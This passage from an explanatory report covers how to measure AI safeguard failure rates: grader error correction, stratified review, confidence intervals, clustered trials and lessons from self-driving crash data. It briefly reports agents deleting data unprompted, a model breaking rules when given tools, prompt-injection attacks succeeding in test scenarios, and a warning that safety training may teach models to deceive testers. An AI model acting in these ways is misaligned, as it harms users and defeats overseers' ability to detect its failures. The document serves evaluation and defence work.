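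Uber uses a design of this kind to check a filter that keeps its customer-facing agents to their intended work, so that a ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't give medical advice. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looks for the filter's mistakes in live traffic. A stronger model judges sampled interactions, using a description of what the agent is for. It isn't shown the filter's decision, which might sway it. Reviewers then settle the cases in which the model and the filter disagree, and check some of the cases in which the two agree, since both can be wrong.

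Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. On their own benchmark, which contains many deliberately difficult requests, the best version wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly allowed 4.7% of those it should have stopped. The lower production rates are plausible, but the paper reports them without a sample size or period. It is also unclear whether the 1% includes prompts rejected for exceeding a length limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. If most of these prompts are legitimate, the rate of wrongful blocks can be below 1% only if it excludes them.

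### Why blocks, complaints and incidents are not failure rates

Operators usually have numbers that are easier to collect, such as how many requests a filter blocked. But a filter's failures to prevent harm are among the requests it let through. If the number of blocks doubles in a week, there may have been twice as many attacks, or an update may have made the filter block harmless requests. Pal and colleagues use block rates to find cases worth investigating, not as error rates.

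User complaints miss failures that the user doesn't notice or doesn't mind. A person who wanted a harmful reply and got one has no reason to complain, and a person who received false information may believe it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which was not the airline's policy, and a tribunal later held the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures and judged that 53% were silent, meaning that neither monitoring nor routine evaluation flagged them. That percentage is uncertain, because it comes from one independent researcher and a small sample. The share among all failures may be higher, because public cases exclude failures that nobody discovered.

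Incident registries have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. This share depends on how events become public, so Kumar and colleagues reject reading it as the proportion of all agent failures that hurt somebody. The table shows the whole catalogue.

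| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with harm would fall even if agents were no safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Without those 75, the share with harm would be 31% instead of 24%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

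We also can't isolate the effect of autonomy on harm from the registry, because the records about autonomous systems and assistants come from different mixes of sources. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems come from real use.

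Reweighting can't turn these counts into failure rates, because the registry has no exposure data. It does not record how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and companies seldom publicise a safeguard that worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates, rank vendors or judge how well safeguards perform, even though their employer sells agent-security products and could have used an alarming number. They cite NASA's voluntary aviation safety reporting system as a precedent, since NASA also warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

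Incident records are still useful for deciding what to measure. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent test cases that all involve an attacker. In the registry, 92 records describe failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting data without being told to. A grader for live traffic that looked only for successful attacks would miss these failures.

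### Per post and per view

Social media companies have long had to measure rare harm in a huge volume of traffic. Meta and YouTube publish estimates of how often people see content that breaks the rules, so their denominator is views instead of posts. They estimate this by sampling views and having reviewers label the content shown.

The rate per post and the rate per view can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million posts break the rules, a rate of 0.1% per post. If harmless posts get 100 views each and moderators remove the bad ones after about 10, only about 0.01% of views show banned content. If moderators miss one bad post and it gets a million views, the rate per view rises to about 1%, while the rate per post is still 0.1%.

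A reply in a private chat normally has one reader, so a chatbot's rates per reply and per view are nearly the same. They differ when one output is viewed or used many times. Thousands of people may read one false health claim in a public post drafted by an assistant, and a faulty line of code from an agent may run every night for a year. The operator of such a product should count views or uses as well as outputs.

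### How grader errors change the measured rate

Even with a perfect sample, the grader's own errors can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for attack success rates, and it applies equally to live traffic:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

The first term is the real failures that the grader catches, and the second is the harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If 1 reply in 10,000 is a failure, a million replies contain 100 failures. A grader that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless replies. The measured rate would be about 1,090 per million, roughly 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged replies would be failures.

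This grader would also make progress hard to see. Halving the true rate to 50 per million would reduce the number of flags by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045, and a product that never failed would still have a measured rate of 1,000 per million. Catching more of the real failures would help little, because nearly all of the flags are false positives. For a rare failure, the false-positive rate has to be well below the true rate for the raw count to be informative.

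Grader errors can also make two equally safe systems appear to fail at different rates. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 0.5, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the first appears to fail at a rate of 0.46 and the second at 0.60. It follows that the grader detects 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, while for the second system it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Most of its errors are missed failures for the first system and false alarms for the second.

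Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases in which graders' accuracy depended on which model wrote the reply. Two graders often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Other researchers have found that models used as graders favour their own output. In live traffic, the same problem can arise when an operator replaces a model. If the new model writes longer replies or refuses in an unfamiliar way, the measured rate may change even though the true rate hasn't. The people who check the grader therefore need a sample from each model, and preferably from each major language.

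### Correcting the rate

If the operator knows the grader's two error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works well for Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems, giving (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second, so the apparent difference disappears.

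When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's estimated false-positive rate can make the corrected rate badly wrong. In the example with 1,090 flags per million, the operator subtracts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 per million, and divides the remaining 90 by about 0.9, which gives the correct rate of 100 per million. If a check of the grader had put its false-positive rate at 0.09% instead, the corrected rate would be 211 per million, more than twice the true rate. With an estimate of 0.11%, it would be −11 per million, which is impossible. An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the operator estimated that the grader caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be about 113 per million.

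Few operators will know their grader's false-positive rate exactly. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 10,000 harmless replies would produce 10 false positives on average, but could easily produce 5 or 15 by chance. The corrected rate would be about 656 per million with 5 false positives and negative with 15. Rounding a negative result up to zero and reporting that the product has no failures would be a serious mistake.

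### Reviewing the riskiest replies first

For rare failures, having people review the flagged replies is usually better than subtracting an estimate of the false flags. In the example, reviewers who read all 1,090 flagged replies would find the 90 real failures. They would still have to look for the 10 that the grader missed among almost a million other replies.

*Stratified sampling* divides the traffic into groups, or strata, by apparent risk, and reviewers read a larger share of the riskier ones. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of all traffic. If *W* is that share and *r* is the fraction of the stratum's reviewed replies that failed, the overall rate is the sum of *W* × *r* over all strata.

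The table shows an invented example with a million replies and 100 failures. The grader now gives each reply a risk score, and reviewers have time to read 10,000 replies.

| Risk score | Replies | True failures | Replies reviewed | Failures found | Replies each stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 16 | 5,000 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
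| Low | 979,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0 | about 245 | 0 |

The estimate is 96 failures per million, close to the true 100. A simple random sample of 10,000 replies would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Without the weights, 84 failures in 10,000 reviewed replies would give a failure rate of 0.84%, 84 times the true rate.

The low-risk stratum is the estimate's main weakness. One failure among the 4,000 replies reviewed there would add about 245 to the estimate, which could more than triple it. Finding no failures in the sample does not show that the stratum has none. If users discover a kind of harmful request that the grader doesn't recognise, the replies will receive low scores and almost all of them will go unread. Operators should therefore keep reviewing some low-risk replies even when months of review have found no failures.

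Uber's procedure needs similar weights. If reviewers check every case where the judge and the filter disagree but only one in a hundred where they agree, each error found among the agreements has to count as a hundred errors. Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as a failure will inflate a low failure rate, just as the grader did, so a second person should confirm the failures, especially those with large weights.

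### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving car companies have published more data on performance in real use than AI developers have on their safeguards, and miles driven are a natural unit of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to show how easily people draw conclusions from records collected for another purpose.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the times when the automation stops driving or the human takes over. The number of disengagements per mile is not a reliable safety score, because it also depends on the roads and the test drivers. A company that tests on quiet roads will probably have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, and a cautious driver will take over more often than a relaxed one.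 The reports have also left out private roads, simulation and testing in other states. According to Lin and colleagues, the state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. California has since broadened its reporting rules, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports instead. Crashes are closer to what people care about, but the reports don't include the miles driven. They may also be unverified, and several can describe the same crash.

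The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tried to turn these reports into rates. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. These included 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. Zoox's low count does not show that its cars were the safest, because nobody outside the company knew how far they had driven. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that companies do not have to publish comparable mileage, but Waymo does so voluntarily.

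Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

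| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The hardest part is finding a comparable crash rate for human drivers. Waymo has to report even a slight touch that damages a bumper, while human drivers often don't report such contact to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. It limits the human data to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

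For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are never reported to police. If Waymo did this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

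The choice of location matters as much. The human benchmark for crashes with injuries is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below Phoenix's. Someone could therefore understate or exaggerate the improvement by using the wrong city's benchmark.

IIHS and Waymo agree closely on crashes with injuries, which IIHS found to be 81% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. IIHS's figures for individual cities cover all crashes that people would report to the police, including those without injuries, over a much shorter total distance. These crashes were only 35% less frequent than for human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more frequent in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The city figures don't contradict Waymo's figures for injuries, but they show that a large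 reduction in one kind of harm need not extend to another.

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out good practice for such studies. It requires researchers to define crashes and miles consistently for both groups, and to account for location, road type and operating conditions. Waymo says that its research follows the checklist and has published an assessment of its own compliance. Several people who wrote the checklist also wrote Waymo's safety studies, which makes the assessment less independent. The requirements are still sensible, and they apply equally well to comparisons of chatbots with and without a filter.

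### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues identify four types of mismatch that can arise between a measurement and the claim it is supposed to support. They propose an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what must be true for the data to support the claim. The table adds an AI safeguard example to each type.

| Mismatch | Example from driving | Example for a chatbot filter | What the contract has to state |
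|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few disengagements as proof of safety | Treating many blocked requests as proof that the filter prevents harm | The quality in question, and why the chosen outcome represents it |
| Exposure | Counting crashes without miles | Counting incidents without at-risk requests | The denominator |
| Domain | Applying results from Phoenix to San Francisco | Applying results for English to Swahili | The users, places and conditions that the claim covers |
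| Capture and governance | Companies differ in which crashes they hear about | One operator samples conversations, another waits for complaints | How the operator records and classifies events; who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is |

Lin and colleagues want evaluators to begin with the claim and then work out which data it needs. An operator that starts with its logs will tend to make whatever claim they seem to support. This planning is best done before launch, because an operator can't recover some data later, such as records of when its filter was running.

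Lin and colleagues have not tested their proposed contract, and they acknowledge that it may need changes for systems other than cars. It also can't resolve a conflict of interest that they describe. The operator has the best data on exposure and failures but also the most to gain from a low failure rate. An outsider has less reason to favour the product but usually can't see the traffic. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for mileage data, so it was an independent check on which crashes to count but not on the distance driven.

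Lin and colleagues do not want to exclude operators, since many evaluations would be impossible without them. They recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis or audit it through controlled access to the data. An auditor who receives 10,000 conversations from a chatbot's operator can check the grading, but can't tell whether the operator left out the worst weeks or the least careful customers. To check that, the auditor has to draw the sample from the full logs.

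Privacy rules limit how long conversations can be audited. Uber, for example, removes or redacts sensitive content and deletes what it keeps after a fixed period. A year later, an auditor may find the counts but none of the conversations behind them, so the operator has to arrange the audit before the conversations are deleted.

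## How precise is a reported rate, and what do zero failures show?

A tester who sends 1,000 at-risk requests through the hypothetical filter and counts 10 failures has measured a failure rate of 1%. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind might produce 6 failures, or 15. A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved the measured rate from the true rate. If many testers each took their own sample and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

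Most testers calculate the interval with a normal approximation:

measured rate ± 1.96 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of trials. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For 10 failures in 1,000 trials it gives 0.38% to 1.62%.

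The approximation works poorly when there are few failures. One failure in 100 trials gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%, but a failure rate can't be negative. No failures in 100 gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the filter perfect. Published results sometimes have the same problem. Anthropic reported a failure rate of 6% with a margin of 7 points for Fable 5.1 in long conversations about self-harm on claude.ai, which would give an interval from −1% to 13%. Three failures in 50 conversations would produce that rate and margin, and a better method would give an interval from 2% to 16%.

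Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 trials, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of their cases involved rare failures, for which the intervals do much worse. If a filter truly fails 1% of the time, only about 63% of the intervals from 100-trial tests contain the true rate, because each test has a 37% chance of finding no failures and producing a zero-width interval at 0%.

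### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The normal approximation calculates the standard error from the measured rate, so the error vanishes when the measured rate is zero. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating a standard error for every possible true rate. It keeps all the rates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the measured rate. For *x* failures in *n* trials, this works out as

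(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84).

One failure in 100 gives (2.92 ± 2.74) ÷ 103.84, or 0.18% to 5.4%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of producing as few failures as were observed, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of producing as many. For one failure in 100 trials, the interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate were 5.4%, 100 trials would produce at most one failure about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.03%, they would produce at least one about 2.5% of the time.

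| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which treats all rates as equally likely before updating on the results. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. Their advice is reasonable for a test of mathematical ability, but a safety claim may justify the extra width. If a filter's true failure rate is 1% and the tester runs 100 trials, the 95% Wilson interval contains that rate 92% of the time and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. Of these methods, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

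### The rule of three

Suppose a filter has a true failure rate *p* and passes *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

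*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

No failures in 1,000 trials therefore leaves an upper bound of 0.3%. At that rate, a million at-risk requests would lead to 3,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. (The table's bounds for 0 of 100 are above 3% because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which changes the 3 to about 3.7. A report should state which kind of bound it gives.)

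In the simulated bank described earlier, Llama 3.1 gave no rule-breaking advice when it could only reply in text. With 50 prompts in each category, the true rate for a category could still have been about 6%. When it had tools, it broke the rules on 63% of plain requests, a difference far too large for this uncertainty to matter. But a developer trying to show that a safeguard had reduced failures from 4% to 1% would learn very little from 50 prompts.

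The same equation gives the number of trials needed to see a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million trials, running 10 million trials gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and it takes about 30 million to raise the chance to 95%. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day receives 30 million in under an hour. Judging the replies is harder than collecting them, since a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would raise about 30,000 false alarms.

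### How many miles show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

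That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%. The precision of a rate depends on the number of failures observed, and a 20% margin requires about 96 failures, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

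Testers of AI safeguards also need about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate to within a fifth of its value. That takes about 9,600 at-risk requests if the rate is 1%, and about 960 million if it is one in ten million.

More common harms require fewer miles. Under the zero-failure rule, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate. Fleets have also grown since 2016. Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June, close to the 275 million needed for deaths. The distance alone does not show whether the fleet has met the standard for deaths, because that also depends on how many deaths occurred, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

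Waymo's March data show how much the meaning of a zero can vary. In three areas, its cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death, so the company's comparison shows a 100% reduction in each. The number of crashes expected at the human rate is the mileage in each area multiplied by Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, and the upper bound on Waymo's own rate is 3 divided by the mileage.

| Area | Miles, millions | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate per million miles |
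|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.56 |

A chart without error bars would show the same 100% reduction for Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the upper bound is well below the human rate, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But in Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of no such crashes over the same distance.

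### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often false in AI tests. A tester may send the same prompt 50 times, and a prompt that gets past the filter once will probably do so again. A user who finds a way through in one turn of a conversation can continue in the next. Developers also generate test prompts from templates, and 100 prompts that differ only in the name of a poison may all test the same weakness.

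Suppose the 1,000 at-risk requests came from 100 templates, with ten prompts from each, and all 10 failures came from one template. The measured rate is still 1%. But if prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to 100 independent trials with one failure. The Clopper–Pearson interval then widens from 0.48–1.83% to 0.03–5.4%, with an upper limit about three times as high.

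Most clusters fall between complete independence and complete agreement. If each cluster has *m* trials and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 requests are worth about 182 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate this effect from the results. The method adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster, and the term is positive when both results are on the same side of the average. In the template example, it raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.99 percentage points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was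 only 10% larger, so a tester can't assume a fixed correction.

Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is a more extreme case, because all 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, while clustering by scenario gives 0.52. The estimated share of such scenarios that an attacker could break is one in 14, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.2% to 34%. Testing more scenarios would narrow that interval, but another thousand attempts in each of the existing ones would hardly change it.

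The clustered formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a standard error of zero, as the ordinary formula does. If the filter had no failures on the 1,000 prompts from the 100 templates, the upper bound would be 0.3% if the prompts were independent and 3% if each template counted only once. The results can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth, so the cautious choice is to report 3% or to write more templates.

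### Advice for small tests

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for statistics in AI evaluation. It recommends publishing each result with its standard error and the number of questions and clusters. Testers who ask the model each question several times should average the scores for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating every answer as a separate question would make the result look more precise than it is.

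Asking a model the same question several times reduces only the error that comes from randomness in its answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce the variance in this example by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions remains a source of error.

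Some testers instead make the model less random by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most probable wording. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the overall error. In safety tests it can also hide rare failures, because a model that always gives its most probable reply will never show a failure that otherwise occurs once in 1,000 tries.

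Miller also recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance. In one worked example, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models. Detecting a difference of that size is adequate for many tests of ability, but a filter's failure rate could rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and change by only 0.9 percentage points.

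Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that results need error bars, but object to his reliance on the central limit theorem for small tests. In their simulations with clustered questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when the sample was small. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between clusters contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. They supply code for the model, which needs negligible extra computation.

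In "Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints", Bowyer et al. advise against using the normal approximation for smaller samples, but they deliberately give no exact threshold. For rare failures, even thousands of results may be too few. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 trials, the same chance as a filter with a 1% rate in 100 trials. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures, which is a better rule for safety tests because it is based on the number of failures instead of the number of trials.

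*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, describes every method in it as decades old. It also points out that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers need to keep the result for each item and a record of which items belong together, because nobody can calculate a clustered interval from an average alone.

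### Errors that an interval does not include

A confidence interval covers only the error from drawing a limited sample, and it assumes that the sample came from the right population. In the earlier example, the filter fails on 0.5% of easy requests and 10.5% of hard ones, which averages to 1% in real use. A tester who ran 100,000 easy requests would probably measure about 0.5%, with an interval from 0.46% to 0.55%. That interval does not contain the true rate of 1%, and testing more easy requests would only narrow it around the wrong number.

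Attackers cause a different problem because they change the failure rate after the test. If a filter blocks all 1,000 attacks from last month, the result puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of similar attacks, but it doesn't limit how often a new method could succeed if someone invents it after studying the filter. Forecasts that extrapolate from near-failures have the same limitation.

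Developers can also invalidate the bound by retesting a filter on the same requests they used to adjust it. Suppose a developer adjusts the filter until it stops all 10 of the attacks that got through, then reruns the same 1,000 requests and finds no failures. The rule of three does not apply to this result, because the developer chose the adjustment to pass those requests. A fresh sample of 1,000 would make the bound valid again.

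A greater risk is that training a model to pass a safety test may hide its failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot. The author warns that training a model not to deceive its testers may also train it to deceive them more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The interval for the failure rate would then be correct only for behaviour in the test.

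### How low does the rate have to be?

How low a failure rate must be depends on how severe the harm would be. Risk assessors in heavy industry usually plot each danger on a *risk matrix* by its yearly probability and the severity of its consequences. According to the MIRI essay, the highest risk that well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. That is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Kalra and Paddock give 32,719 US road deaths for 2013, which is about 1 per 10,000 people in a population of some 316 million.

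Other activities have very different limits. The MIRI essay gives NASA's threshold for a crewed mission as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. The physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in 1,000,000. The essay argues for halting work on superintelligent AI. Its author calls the industrial figures very approximate, so they are useful as orders of magnitude rather than as standards.

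To use a yearly tolerance for an AI safeguard's failures, an operator has to divide it by the yearly exposure to get a failure rate. The table does this with invented tolerances for a product that gets a million at-risk requests a year. It also shows how many independent trials without a failure would demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence.

| Failures the operator would tolerate | Maximum failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
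|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in ten years | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million |

A chatbot's rude replies might belong in the first row, and its help with a biological weapon might belong in the last row or need a maximum rate well below the one listed there. If the product grows to ten million at-risk requests a year, every maximum rate has to fall by a factor of ten, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

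A limit on each person's risk can also allow many deaths in total. If one at-risk request in a million led to the user's death, somebody who made 100 such requests a year would reach the oil industry's limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. With ten million such users, that would mean 1,000 deaths a year. Industrial assessors apply stricter limits to accidents that could kill many people, and the developer of a widely used model would need to do the same.

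Direct testing often can't demonstrate such low rates. Demonstrating even NASA's 1 in 270 would take about 800 missions in a row without a death, far more than the agency has flown. Engineers instead rely on detailed models of how equipment fails and on several layers of protection. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend simulations and pilot programmes to supplement test driving, along with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

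Layers can also make low failure rates easier to test in AI. A tester can run about 3,000 failure-free trials each on a model and a filter to show that each fails on fewer than one in 1,000 at-risk requests. If their failures were independent, both would fail on fewer than one request in a million. But the requests that get past the model may also get past the filter, so the tester still has to measure the two together.

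## Which metrics allow a fair comparison of two interventions?

Suppose one filter cuts a chatbot's failure rate from 20% of at-risk requests to 2%, and another cuts a different chatbot's rate from 4% to 1%. There are three common ways to state such improvements. The *absolute reduction* is the rate without the filter minus the rate with it. The *relative reduction* is the absolute reduction divided by the rate without the filter, calculated the same way as a vaccine's efficacy. The *number needed to treat*, which doctors use for drugs, is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, and here it gives the number of at-risk requests the filter has to treat to prevent one harm.

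| | From 20% to 2% | From 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 18 points | 3 points |
| Relative reduction | 90% | 75% |
| At-risk requests treated per harm prevented | 5.6 | 33 |
| Failure rate that remains | 2% | 1% |

The first filter looks six times as good as the second by absolute reduction but only slightly better by relative reduction, and the second chatbot is still the safer product. The two measures can also rank filters in opposite orders. A fall in the failure rate from 20% to 5% is larger in absolute terms than a fall from 4% to 0.4% (15 percentage points against 3.6), but smaller in relative terms (75% against 90%).

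An operator who wants to know how many harms a filter will prevent in its own product needs the absolute reduction. The number treated helps the operator estimate costs, as long as it includes every request the filter screens. If one request in 1,000 is at risk, the first filter screens about 5,600 requests for each harm it prevents.

A relative reduction measured on one product may not hold on another with a different baseline. A chatbot with a 4% failure rate may have a low rate because its safety training already handles the easy requests. The remaining requests could be hard for a filter too, so a filter that removed 90% of the harm elsewhere might remove only half of it here. Anthropic's probes against hidden instructions removed 76% of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 but had no clear effect on Mythos 5. The claude.ai system prompt had a steadier effect on Fable 5.1. It removed 91% of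 failures on single harmful requests and 85% in long conversations about self-harm, where the baseline was more than seven times as high. A relative reduction can therefore hold at a different baseline, but a developer who relies on this has to show that the requests and the model are similar, or measure the effect again.

All three figures also count a blocked reply as a prevented harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. If a filter blocks 90 replies and half contain only what the user could have found with a search engine, the filter has probably prevented far fewer than 90 harms.

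### Better in the laboratory, worse in use

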